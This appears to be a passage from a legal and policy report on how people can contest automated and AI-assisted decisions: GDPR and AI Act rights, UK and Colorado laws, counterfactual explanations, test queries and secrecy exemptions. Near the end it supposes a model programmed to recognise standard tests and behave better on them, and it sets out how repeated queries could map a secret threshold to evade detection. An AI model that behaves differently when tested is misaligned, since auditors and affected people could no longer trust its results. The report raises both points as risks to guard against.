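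People may not be especially inclined to trust computers, though. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. The experiments did not find that participants followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, since officials who screen travellers also defer to one another.

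The 44 per cent reversal rate for Michigan's investigators is real-world evidence of the same weakness. The rate for the computer alone was 85 per cent, so the investigators apparently did better, unless the agency sent them the stronger cases. But a reviewer who relies on the same averaged wages as the software will repeat its mistake. The Houston teachers alleged something worse, that supervisors had to bring their own classroom ratings into line with the SAS scores. The district denied it, and Smith thought the evidence left the question open. If the allegation was true, the ratings were not an independent second opinion, and the score was in effect counted twice.

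European passenger screening shows that human review of automated matches can work. The Court of Justice noted in *Ligue des droits humains* that officials who checked the matches individually in 2018 and 2019 rejected at least five out of six. That rate reflects badly on the software, but the reviewers evidently did not treat a match as proof. A reviewer probably needs information the software didn't have, time to look at it, and no penalty for disagreeing.

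### Where governments use such systems now

American monitoring of visa holders' speech is the most contested current example, and much about it remains unproven. In autumn 2025, three labour unions sued the State Department and other agencies. They allege that officials use AI and other automated tools to search immigrants' social media for views the government dislikes, and that fear of losing a visa has made people stop posting. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the unions, Femia (2026) reports in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* that a federal district court refused to dismiss the case in October 2026. The ruling lets the unions proceed and seek evidence, but it does not establish that AI selected anyone.

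The government has acknowledged reviewing visa holders' posts. In October 2025 the State Department announced that it had revoked the visas of six people over comments about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. There is less evidence about its use of AI. Axios reported in March 2025, citing officials, that the department was using AI to look for students who appeared to support Hamas. But that July, at the trial in another lawsuit, *AAUP v. Rubio*, an official testified that human analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, most of them from the website Canary Mission.

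A student who has lost a visa would want to know whether the name came from a website or a model. If it came from a website, the student can challenge the reliability of the people who run it. If it came from a model, the more likely errors are that a joke was treated as a serious statement or that the account belongs to someone else.

Passenger screening is better documented. European law requires such screening and describes in general terms what its criteria must be. In the United States, Customs and Border Protection has published privacy assessments of its Automated Targeting System, which compares travellers with watchlists and with rules about suspicious patterns, but the rules are secret. The Department of Homeland Security announced in June 2025 that it was ending Quiet Skies, one of the programmes TSA was running when Aly Abdellatif sued.

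### What software makes easier

Human analysts are not a very high standard to compare software with. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. An analyst may be just as sincerely wrong about why a file looked suspicious, and there is no good way to find out. Asking the analyst to look at the file again with a different nationality on it won't work, because the analyst remembers the original.

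A tester can do that with software. Software can also keep a complete log, so when one case reveals a faulty rule, the agency can look up every other case the rule affected. Michigan could review two years of findings, including those about people who had never complained. By contrast, it is unclear how many other FBI agents misread the form that Kelley filled in backwards.

The organisers of the Lawfare workshop concluded that automated decisions could be contestable, "perhaps even better than current systems", if designers plan for it from the beginning. They thought that some techniques might be incompatible with contestability, and that agencies should not use those to make decisions about individuals. They also recommended that people be able to rely on any fact relevant to the legal standard, even if the software never considers it. That would have helped in Michigan, where MiDAS had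 no way to take account of an honest mistake.

These advantages depend on the owner's cooperation. Houston could have paid SAS to rerun the scores and chose not to. A rerun also has to use the same version of the model and the same data as the original decision. A language model can give different answers to the same question unless the operator fixes its random settings. If it flags the same file in only six runs out of ten, the person contesting the result could use that variation to show that the original flag was largely due to chance.

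## Which laws let people contest automated decisions, and what do they exempt?

The Houston teachers and the Michigan benefit claimants had to rely on constitutional rights to due process. Several governments have since passed laws on automated decisions, and most require some form of notice, reasons and human review. These laws also contain exemptions, which are widest for security decisions like the one that kept Saad bin Khalid off his flight.

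### A score can be the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if legislation authorises them. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

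Organisations must tell people that they make such decisions. Under Article 15 a person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company that produced a score could try to avoid it by saying that someone else made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold a bank a score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. If that were right, she could not have got a full explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the bank did not have the information to do so.

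In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by Mondaq) when deciding whether to deal with the person. This rule is sensible wherever one organisation judges people and another acts on the judgment. The watchlist works in much the same way, although it falls outside EU law. The rule doesn't specify how heavily the third party must rely on the score, so an organisation can still argue, as Houston did, that its staff treat the score as one factor among several.

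### The ten-euro phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) is the leading case on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret and went to court, where it lost in 2019. It had told CK only that its method gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

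Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the judgment, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. She sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the formula;
- the value the company had assigned her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

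The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received showed her credit as very good.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse for failing to explain it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

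The words "actually applied" are the most useful part of the ruling. A leaflet about credit scoring in general does not meet that standard, and neither should a plausible account that a language model writes afterwards if it does not match what produced the score. If Dun & Bradstreet did calculate a good rating for CK but sent the phone company a bad one, it had to explain the difference.

The ruling gave CK less than the expert had recommended. She can check that the company holds the right data about her. The Vienna court had also asked whether she must receive enough information to check that the company's explanation is true, but the Court of Justice did not give her that. An organisation that invents an explanation breaks the law, but someone other than the person affected will usually have to discover it.

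### Who argues for CK?

Austrian law generally let companies refuse access to personal data if access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

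This is quite close to the procedure for closed material, and it is better than letting the company decide. The GDPR's preamble says that protecting secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information", so CK should always get some information.

No one argues for her in this procedure. The Vienna court asked what rights the excluded person must have when a case involves trade secrets or other people's data. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered these questions together with several others, without naming any such rights. Its ruling does not provide for a special advocate or a lawyer bound to confidentiality.

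EU law gives companies a stronger right to see the evidence when they sue each other over trade secrets. Judges may restrict who sees the material, but they must include at least one person from each side, along with that side's lawyers. If Dun & Bradstreet sued a rival for stealing its formula, someone from the rival could read the evidence at trial, whereas CK might have to rely on a judge to read it for her.

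She probably needs an advocate less than Khalid does, though, because she can see her own data and only the calculation is hidden. The ruling doesn't stop a national court from appointing an expert to test the calculation, or from letting her lawyer see the formula under a promise of confidentiality, but it doesn't require either. Without an expert, a judge may find it very difficult to tell whether a company's account of its model is honest.

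### When the secret is about security

Security secrets are a harder case than trade secrets. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national legislation restrict people's rights for many purposes, including national security, defence, public security and crime prevention. The restriction must respect the essence of the right and be necessary and proportionate. Where relevant, the legislation must also contain safeguards against abuse and provide for telling people about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. This exception leaves room for a policy of neither confirming nor denying. But an official can't invoke Article 23 merely by asserting that something is sensitive, because a legislature must first have enacted the restriction.

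The GDPR does not cover national security work outside the scope of EU law, and a separate directive covers the police. Under that directive, if the police refuse a person's request, the person can ask the data protection authority to check the records. The authority need only tell the person that it has made all the necessary checks, a response similar to the letters from DHS TRIP.

In November 2023, however, the Court of Justice held that a Belgian man who had lost a job opportunity because he could not get a security clearance must be able to challenge the authority's conclusion in court. If he has received only the minimum answer, the judges must be able to examine the reasons and evidence behind it. That gives him two independent checks, the authority's and the court's, although he may not be able to contribute much to either. According to *Ligue des droits humains*, passengers flagged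 under the EU's airline data rules are in a similar position if state security is at stake.

### The AI Act's explanation, and when it starts

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when someone relies on the output of a "high-risk" system to make a decision that seriously affects a person. That person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. An annex to the Act lists the systems, which include certain tools used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. The right exists even if an official made the final choice, so it avoids the argument about "solely".

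Article 86 does not require anyone to reconsider the decision. It is also subject to restrictions in other EU or national law, so if a government has validly limited explanations about police work, those limits still apply when the police use an AI system.

Article 2 goes further and excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public agency or a private contractor. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, a system that an intelligence service shares with ordinary police should fall under the Act when the police use it. An outsider would have trouble proving that the police use it, because the Act registers high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control in a non-public section of the EU database.

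In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act through its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for the systems in the annex now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These duties cover law enforcement as well as employment and credit, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes.

But the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the postponement covers only three sections of one chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them is in one of the postponed sections, so for sixteen months people may have a right to an explanation without anyone having to tell them that such a system was involved.

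The right may have little effect during that time anyway, because the rules on which systems count as high-risk are postponed too. A company could argue that Article 86 therefore has nothing to apply to before December 2027. A claimant could reply that the annex already lists the systems. A transitional clause also exempts operators of systems already in use when the postponed duties begin, unless the design later changes significantly. Public authorities using such systems must still comply by 2 August 2030.

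The EU's Omnibus also clarifies how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get documents about an AI system. They ask the national regulator that enforces the AI Act, which must obtain the documents from the system's developer or user if necessary. An individual in a weak legal position could benefit by persuading such a body to look into the system. The same regulation gives companies under investigation by the EU's AI Office a right to see the Office's file, subject to exceptions such as business secrets. People judged by those companies' systems have no equivalent right to see the file on the system.

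### A treaty with a security exception

The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under the treaty, governments should document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights and, where appropriate, give information to the people affected. Article 14 says that this information should be enough for people to contest the decision, which is a good standard. They should also be able to complain to a competent authority.

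However, a government need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still be consistent with international human rights law, so rulings such as *A v. United Kingdom* remain in force. A person labelled a security threat gains nothing new from the treaty and has to rely on these older cases. The treaty binds only governments that ratify it, and much of its wording lets them decide what is appropriate.

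### Britain lets the police check their own decisions

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general restriction on automated decisions, except for those that rely on especially sensitive data such as health or religion. Anyone who makes a significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The duty to inform people is helpful because it applies even if they do not ask.

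Whether human involvement counts as meaningful depends partly on how much the decision relied on profiling, so having a clerk approve every recommendation should not be enough to avoid these rules.

Under the Act, police and other criminal justice bodies can withhold all of these safeguards when necessary for purposes such as protecting an investigation, public security or national security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, though the person may never know that they have done so.

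A review is better than none, but the reviewer works for the body that made the decision and, like the staff who handle watchlist complaints, may only reread the existing records.

British law also has a wider exemption for national security. A minister can certify that the exemption is needed, and the certificate is conclusive evidence unless someone directly affected appeals to a tribunal. The tribunal asks whether the minister had reasonable grounds, so the standard of review is again lenient.

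### American federal agencies

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. In April 2025 the White House's budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on how agencies should use AI. When an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, agencies must meet extra requirements, which include testing the system, monitoring it, and offering "timely human review" and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

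The 2025 memorandum doesn't tell agencies to notify people whom AI has negatively affected, as the 2024 version it replaced did. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the memorandum's requirements in some circumstances. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a person who doesn't get the promised review would probably have to sue under another law.

It does not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence work. The Biden administration published a separate framework for those in October 2024. Under that framework, classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist counted as a high-impact use if the label could affect matters such as their liberty or immigration status. Agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and train the people overseeing it. The framework called for notice and human consideration for the government's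 own employees, but it gave people classified as known or suspected terrorists no right to notice or an appeal. A president can rewrite either kind of document without Congress's approval.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. That date had not changed as of late November, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

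The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The procedure works like this:

1. Before using the tool, the organisation gives notice, which can be a prominent public statement on a website.
2. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe it in plain language and explain what part the tool played.
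3. The person can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.
4. The person can have wrong data corrected and request human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The definition of human review is one of the best parts of the law. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". A Michigan investigator who merely repeated the computer's averaged wage figures would fail that test. The reviewer must also understand the main factors behind the output, but not the source code or the model's weights if these are trade secrets, so the reviewer may be unable to see how the system made a mistake.

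The right to correction covers data but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Someone can correct an inaccurate income figure, but if the figure is right and the resulting score makes no sense, they have to rely on human review.

Organisations do not have to disclose trade secrets, but they must tell the person if they are withholding information for that reason. Many secrecy rules omit this small right, without which the person might have no way of knowing that the explanation is incomplete. Unlike in CK's case, nobody independent checks whether the secret is genuine.

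The security exemptions are broader. The law excludes from "consequential decisions" any activities relating to technology for preventing fraud, countering terrorist financing or complying with sanctions. A separate clause excuses organisations from disclosures that would compromise such programmes if the programmes are legally required, and it does not oblige them to tell the person that they have withheld anything. If a bank's software confuses a customer with someone on a sanctions list, this law may give the customer no help.

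Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation first, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of an employee's time. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this assurance is not binding and asked for a delay of at least twelve months. A person with a bad score could also complain that nothing obliges the office to take up their case.

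California's rules for larger businesses begin on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan says businesses generally must offer either an alternative to the automated decision or an appeal to a human, with exceptions that include some hiring and admissions tools. The rules apply only where the software substantially replaces human judgment, so a company can avoid them by having a competent person review each output, with authority to change it. This exemption is reasonable if the person actually reviews the outputs.

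### What survives a claim of secrecy

These laws place some checks on commercial secrecy. The EU sends commercial secrets to an independent body, and Colorado at least requires the organisation to say that it has withheld something. When the secret concerns national security, most of the laws either exclude the whole activity or let other legislation restrict the rights. None of them guarantees that someone judged by a security agency on secret evidence will receive a gist of it.

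The rights that remain are therefore mostly procedural. Depending on the country, a regulator may check the file, a judge may check the regulator, or another official may review the decision, but none of this gives the person a chance to make an informed reply. For that chance, people have to rely on the general law in cases such as *AF*, *ZZ* and *Kashem*, which applies whether an analyst or a model produced the suspicion. The rule in *AF* would still bind a British minister who used an AI system to select someone for severe restrictions on their liberty, even though the AI statutes exempt the system.

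In ordinary decisions, the most valuable rights are probably those that help people produce evidence. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that a decision-maker should reverse a decision if the data were wrong, if the decision ignored facts that would have changed the outcome, or if equally good models produce conflicting results for the person. They think EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. Colorado's law clearly covers wrong data, and its human reviewers could consider neglected facts, but it gives people no right to learn that another model would have produced the opposite result.

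The table compares the main laws and policies.

| Law or policy | Notice | Reasons | Appeal | If the decision-maker pleads secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, for fully automated decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied | Human intervention and a right to contest; different safeguards if legislation authorises the decision | A regulator or court weighs trade secrets; legislation may restrict rights for security |
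| EU AI Act | From December 2027 for listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to have the decision reconsidered | Other laws may restrict the explanation; systems used only for national security are exempt |
| Council of Europe treaty | Where appropriate | Enough to contest the decision | Complaint to an authority | Governments may exempt national security, but human rights law still applies |
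| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Representations, human intervention and a right to contest | Police may drop the safeguards if a human reconsiders; wider national security exemption |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No instruction to notify individuals | No individual right | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | National security systems are exempt; officials can waive requirements |
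| Colorado, from January 2027 | General notice beforehand, and an individual one after a bad outcome | The tool's role, with types and sources of data on request | Correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable | Trade secrets may stay hidden if the person is told; fraud, sanctions and counter-terrorist financing work is largely exempt |

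## Can explanations and test queries replace access to the evidence?

Researchers have proposed several ways for people to challenge an automated decision without seeing the model that made it. The model's owner could tell them which change in the facts would have changed the decision, or let them test changes themselves. Most of these proposals are meant for loan and job applicants, who don't know the model but do know most of the facts about themselves. Saad bin Khalid did not know the facts alleged about him either, which makes a decision like his much harder to challenge.

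### The smallest change that flips the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that organisations give people counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. She learns that income mattered and what figure the lender used, so she can spot the mistake if she earns £48,000.

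To produce the explanation, a program searches for an altered input *x*′ that gets the desired score *y*′ while staying close to the person's real input *x*. It minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *f* is the model. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises departing from the real facts. The program keeps raising λ, the weight on the first term, until the new score is close enough. The distance is

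*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

which adds up the changes to all the inputs after dividing each by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that input usually varies between people. This distance tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by subtracting twice their debts from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 25. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10 scores 10. She could reach 25 by earning 45 or by cutting her debts to 2.5. The program reports whichever change has the shorter distance, measured as the size of the change divided by the deviation for that quantity. If the deviation is 10 for incomes and 3 for debts, the distances are 1.5 and 2.5, so the program reports the change in income. If the deviation for debts were 6, the distance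 for debts would be 1.25, and the program would report the change in debts instead. Both explanations are true, and which one she receives depends on how the lender chooses to measure distance.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. They asked what changes would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. A different test score was enough for the three white students, but the two black students needed a higher score and would also have had to be white. This is good evidence that race affected those two predictions. But an explanation that doesn't mention race does not show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one way to get a different result.

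### Which mistakes an explanation can expose

Huang and Grote found that counterfactual explanations give people a basis for contesting some decisions but not others, depending on what went wrong.

Explanations and test queries are most promising for challenging discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be all a rejected applicant needs. Other cases take more work. Employers turned down Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, after he did badly on personality tests. He would need to know that a better result would have got him an interview, and to show that his illness had lowered the result and had little to do with the job. Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics, so that changing an applicant's race or sex alone makes no difference but changing both does. With *n* such characteristics there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try,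 which is 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

A person may also be an exception to a generally sound pattern. In one of their invented cases, a health model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegans often lack iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. If he learns that his diet made the difference, he can explain why the pattern doesn't fit him, provided he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

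Counterfactual explanations are a poor tool for finding plain data errors. If a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, an explanation will reveal the error only if it happens to mention that ratio. Showing her the record would be much simpler.

The organisation also has an incentive to choose an unhelpful explanation. An employer could truthfully tell Behm that a PhD would have got him the job. Similarly, an official could tell a traveller that the system would not have flagged him if he had never gone abroad, and leave out the informant's report, which was the main reason he was flagged.

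Even a revealing explanation may not justify reversing the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit records and found an applicant whom it rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money should hardly make someone a better risk. But if the two applications deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, possibly the one it would have accepted. The applicant therefore has good reason to ask for a review, though this alone doesn't justify approving the loan.

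### Letting the person ask the questions

One remedy for selective explanations is to let the person choose what to vary. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a legal right to do so, called counterfactual interrogation:

1. After an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part, the person has 30 days to request access.
2. The person submits altered inputs to a test copy of the version that made the decision.
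3. For each one, the system returns a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but nothing about the model's internals or training data.
4. If the result changes enough, the person can appeal, and the organisation must justify the difference.

A change is big enough if it moves the person across the cut-off or by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 points near the cut-off. Three or more changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination also count. An organisation that has not kept the old version faces a presumption in the person's favour, which gives it a reason not to delete the evidence.

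In Stewart's invented example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 but needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Her employer must then explain why the year should matter. The test does not prove discrimination by itself, because the employer might have a legitimate reason, and an adjudicator would decide whether it does.

This right would have let Eric Loomis find out whether correcting an answer would have changed his risk score.

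Stewart has not tested the mechanism but supports it with a survey of 168 legal cases involving algorithms. Among the resolved cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring, since lawyers seldom take cases they can't prove. The coding probably widened the gap too. One researcher coded every case and counted borderline ones as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims, so plaintiffs with strong cases were more likely to count as having had access. The survey is therefore weak evidence that a right to run tests would help more people win.

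### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people run a limited number of queries, but think people also need the input values the model used, a chance to submit information it didn't use, and a report on whether equally good models give different results for them.

Seeing the inputs and running queries work best together. To overturn a decision because of wrong data, a person has to prove both that the recorded value is wrong and that the correct value would change the result, and a query can prove only the second.

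New information matters because a model considers a fixed set of facts. A student wrongly accused of cheating could produce early drafts, which the software may be unable to consider. The paper proves that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it has extra information. In practice, a human would usually have to consider the new information, and the student would have to explain why it matters.

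Disagreement between models is a less familiar kind of evidence. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random number that starts the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about particular people. Suppose a lender trains 100 models this way, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would accept her. The 70 are wrong if the right answer is to accept her, and the 30 are wrong if it is to refuse, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. The right answer here is the one that a perfect reading of the same inputs would support, whether or not she would in fact repay.

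The 70 models may be correct, so refusing her was not necessarily a mistake. But the lender will find it hard to defend the decision as sound when it depended on a random number.

### If the inputs are secret

A bank gets some of its data from the applicant, some from its own records and some from elsewhere, and Freiesleben and colleagues note that public records it collects may belong to someone else with the same name. For security decisions, the important distinction is whether the person knows about the input:

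| Input | Example | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the person | An answer on a visa form | Check it and vary it |
| Gathered elsewhere, but known to the person | A flight booking or an arrest | Vary it, and check it if officials show the record |
| Gathered secretly | An informant's report or an intercepted call | Nothing, and the person may not know it exists |

Suppose a system flags anyone who scores above 100, and a traveller scores 110. The facts he knows about add 5 points, and an informant's report adds 105. However innocent he makes his travel history in test queries, the system will still flag him. He learns that something he cannot see decided the result, so disputing his flights would not help.

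He could guess what it is and test the guess, for instance by asking what his score would be if he had never met a certain man. If the score drops, the agency has confirmed that the man is in the file. If it stays the same, either the man is not in the file or his presence there does not affect the score. An agency that neither confirms nor denies what is in its files would have to refuse every such question, because refusing only the revealing ones would give away the answer.

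A counterfactual explanation has the same problem. An innocent man would find it very useful to be told "You would not be listed if you had not attended a meeting in Lahore on 3 March 2011", because that gives him a gist of the case against him. An agency that refuses to release the gist will therefore withhold this explanation too.

Disagreement between models is easier to disclose, because the agency need only release a percentage. But the calculation assumes that the inputs are correct. A hundred models given the same false report may well all classify the traveller as dangerous, and their agreement is no evidence that the report is true.

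A judge could also order the agency to run the model again with all the closed material removed. This would expose little of the file and help to show whether the decision rested on that material to the "decisive degree" that mattered in *A*. If the traveller's score fell from 110 to 5, the closed material was clearly decisive. The judge would need expert advice on how to remove it, since models can give odd results on unrealistic inputs. In one early run by Wachter and colleagues, the program returned a negative grade average.

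A judge could also have the agency change a traveller's religion or nationality and run the model again. Judge Pillard could reassure Khalid only that the reasons recorded in his file were permissible. If a model had assessed him, she could have checked whether his religion or nationality affected the result. A changed score would have given him strong evidence of discrimination, but an unchanged score would not have ruled it out, because the model might still have been using his name, language or place of worship as a substitute for either one.

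### What the answers give away

Agencies legitimately worry that people will use test queries to learn how to avoid detection. Suppose a system flags cash payments above a secret limit somewhere between £0 and £10,240. Someone asks about a payment of £5,120. If the system flags it, the limit is in the lower half of the range, so the next question is about £2,560. Each answer halves the remaining range, so *k* answers narrow it to 1/2ᵏ of its original size. After ten answers, the range is only £10 wide.

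Stewart would allow 50 queries per decision and argues that so few could not map a complicated model, because they would cover less than 1 per cent of the possible inputs. That may be true, but an evader does not need a complete map. If there are ten separate limits, 50 yes-or-no queries allow five for each, enough to narrow each limit to 1/32 of its range. In the cash example that is £320, probably close enough for someone who wants to stay safely below the limit. Accomplices could also share their answers.

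Exact scores reveal much more than yes-or-no answers. If a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, anyone who can change one input and see how far the score moves can work out that input's weight. Fifty exact scores would be enough to work out the weights of 49 known inputs, plus the total that everything secret adds. Most modern models are far more complicated than this, but many of the systems governments use are not, and neither was Michigan's.

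The agency could limit its answers to yes or no, but Maria would then lose some of her evidence. Changing her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon raised her score from 0.42 to 0.58. A yes-or-no answer would have hidden this large effect because both scores fall below the 0.60 cutoff.

### Limits, supervisors and representatives

Restricting queries protects the system but always costs the person something:

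| Restriction | What it costs the person |
|---|---|
| A small fixed number of queries | Wrong guesses use up the allowance |
| Only standard tests, run the same way for everyone | They miss errors peculiar to one person |
| An official or judge approves each query | Delay, and the other side may learn the planned defence |
| A cleared representative runs the queries | The person may never hear the results |

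The right number of queries is hard to set. Stewart expects standard tests for race, sex, age and disability to use 10 to 15 of the 50 queries, leaving the rest for testing the person's own suspicions. But Stewart also proposes a limit of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications, which would stop almost anyone from using all 50 within the 30-day window.

Most people would also struggle to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about his own life but not which part of it is relevant. They suggest providing case workers who know the subject, the law and the model, and have seen earlier challenges. This would be expensive, but it would probably help people learn much more from a small allowance of queries.

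In national security cases, Stewart would not allow direct queries. Instead, licensed representatives could run the tests, or a neutral body could hold the results and verify how the system behaved, with a judge reviewing them in private. The paper leaves the design of these institutions to others.

A special advocate with access to both the file and the model could test the model with one report removed at a time, which neither the traveller nor an ordinary advocate can do. The advocate might discover that a single informant accounts for 105 of the 110 points. The advocate would still not know whether the informant was lying, and would need permission to ask the client about it. But the result would show the advocate which question was worth asking and the government which allegation most needed a gist.

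All of these arrangements assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in real decisions. An organisation could program its model to recognise the standard tests and behave better on them, much as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits with unusual queries, and cryptographic proofs could help show that the model tested is the one that made the decision.

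### Could the person give effective instructions?

Under *AF*, a suspect must be able to give a special advocate effective instructions. Suppose Khalid learned from a test that he would not be on the list without the closed material. He could not tell his advocate much, because he would still have no name, place or date to respond to. A gist about a meeting in Lahore would let him tell the advocate that he was at school that day and where to find the attendance records.

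Queries alone therefore do not meet the European minimum whenever the decision depends on a disputed secret fact. They show what the decision would be if a fact were different, but the person must first know which fact officials are relying on. An innocent person given 50 queries instead of a gist would have to guess the accusation.

But a gist may not be enough either when a model made the judgment. In the earlier example, a traveller scored 110 from 2,000 small inputs. The top five added only 8 points, so he would have to get at least seven inputs removed to bring his score down to 100. Officials could list all seven, and he might agree that every one was accurate. He would object that innocent people often do these things, and to support that objection he would need to test how the model treats them.

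The Michigan carpenter could have used both a gist and a test query. The gist would have prompted him to send his payslips. A query with his real earnings, $1,300 a week for five weeks and nothing afterwards, would have shown that the averaging had caused the accusation. He would have needed only one query, because he would already have known from the gist what to change.

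## Can outsiders check the system without revealing its secrets?

The Michigan carpenter could have checked the software's work himself, because the agency had no good reason to hide his own earnings from him. If an agency refuses a traveller both a gist and a test query, somebody else has to do the checking, perhaps an expert with a security clearance or a second AI system. A mathematical proof can also provide part of the check without anyone outside the agency seeing the file.

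### Experts with a security clearance

Special advocates are lawyers, and few lawyers can tell whether a model has gone wrong. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) suggests that courts appoint technical experts as special masters, who carry out specialised tasks for a judge. It also suggests letting several experts test the same software, to preserve some of the contest between two sides in an ordinary trial. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret, has had a similar power since 2015, when it became able to appoint outsiders with expertise in communications technology.

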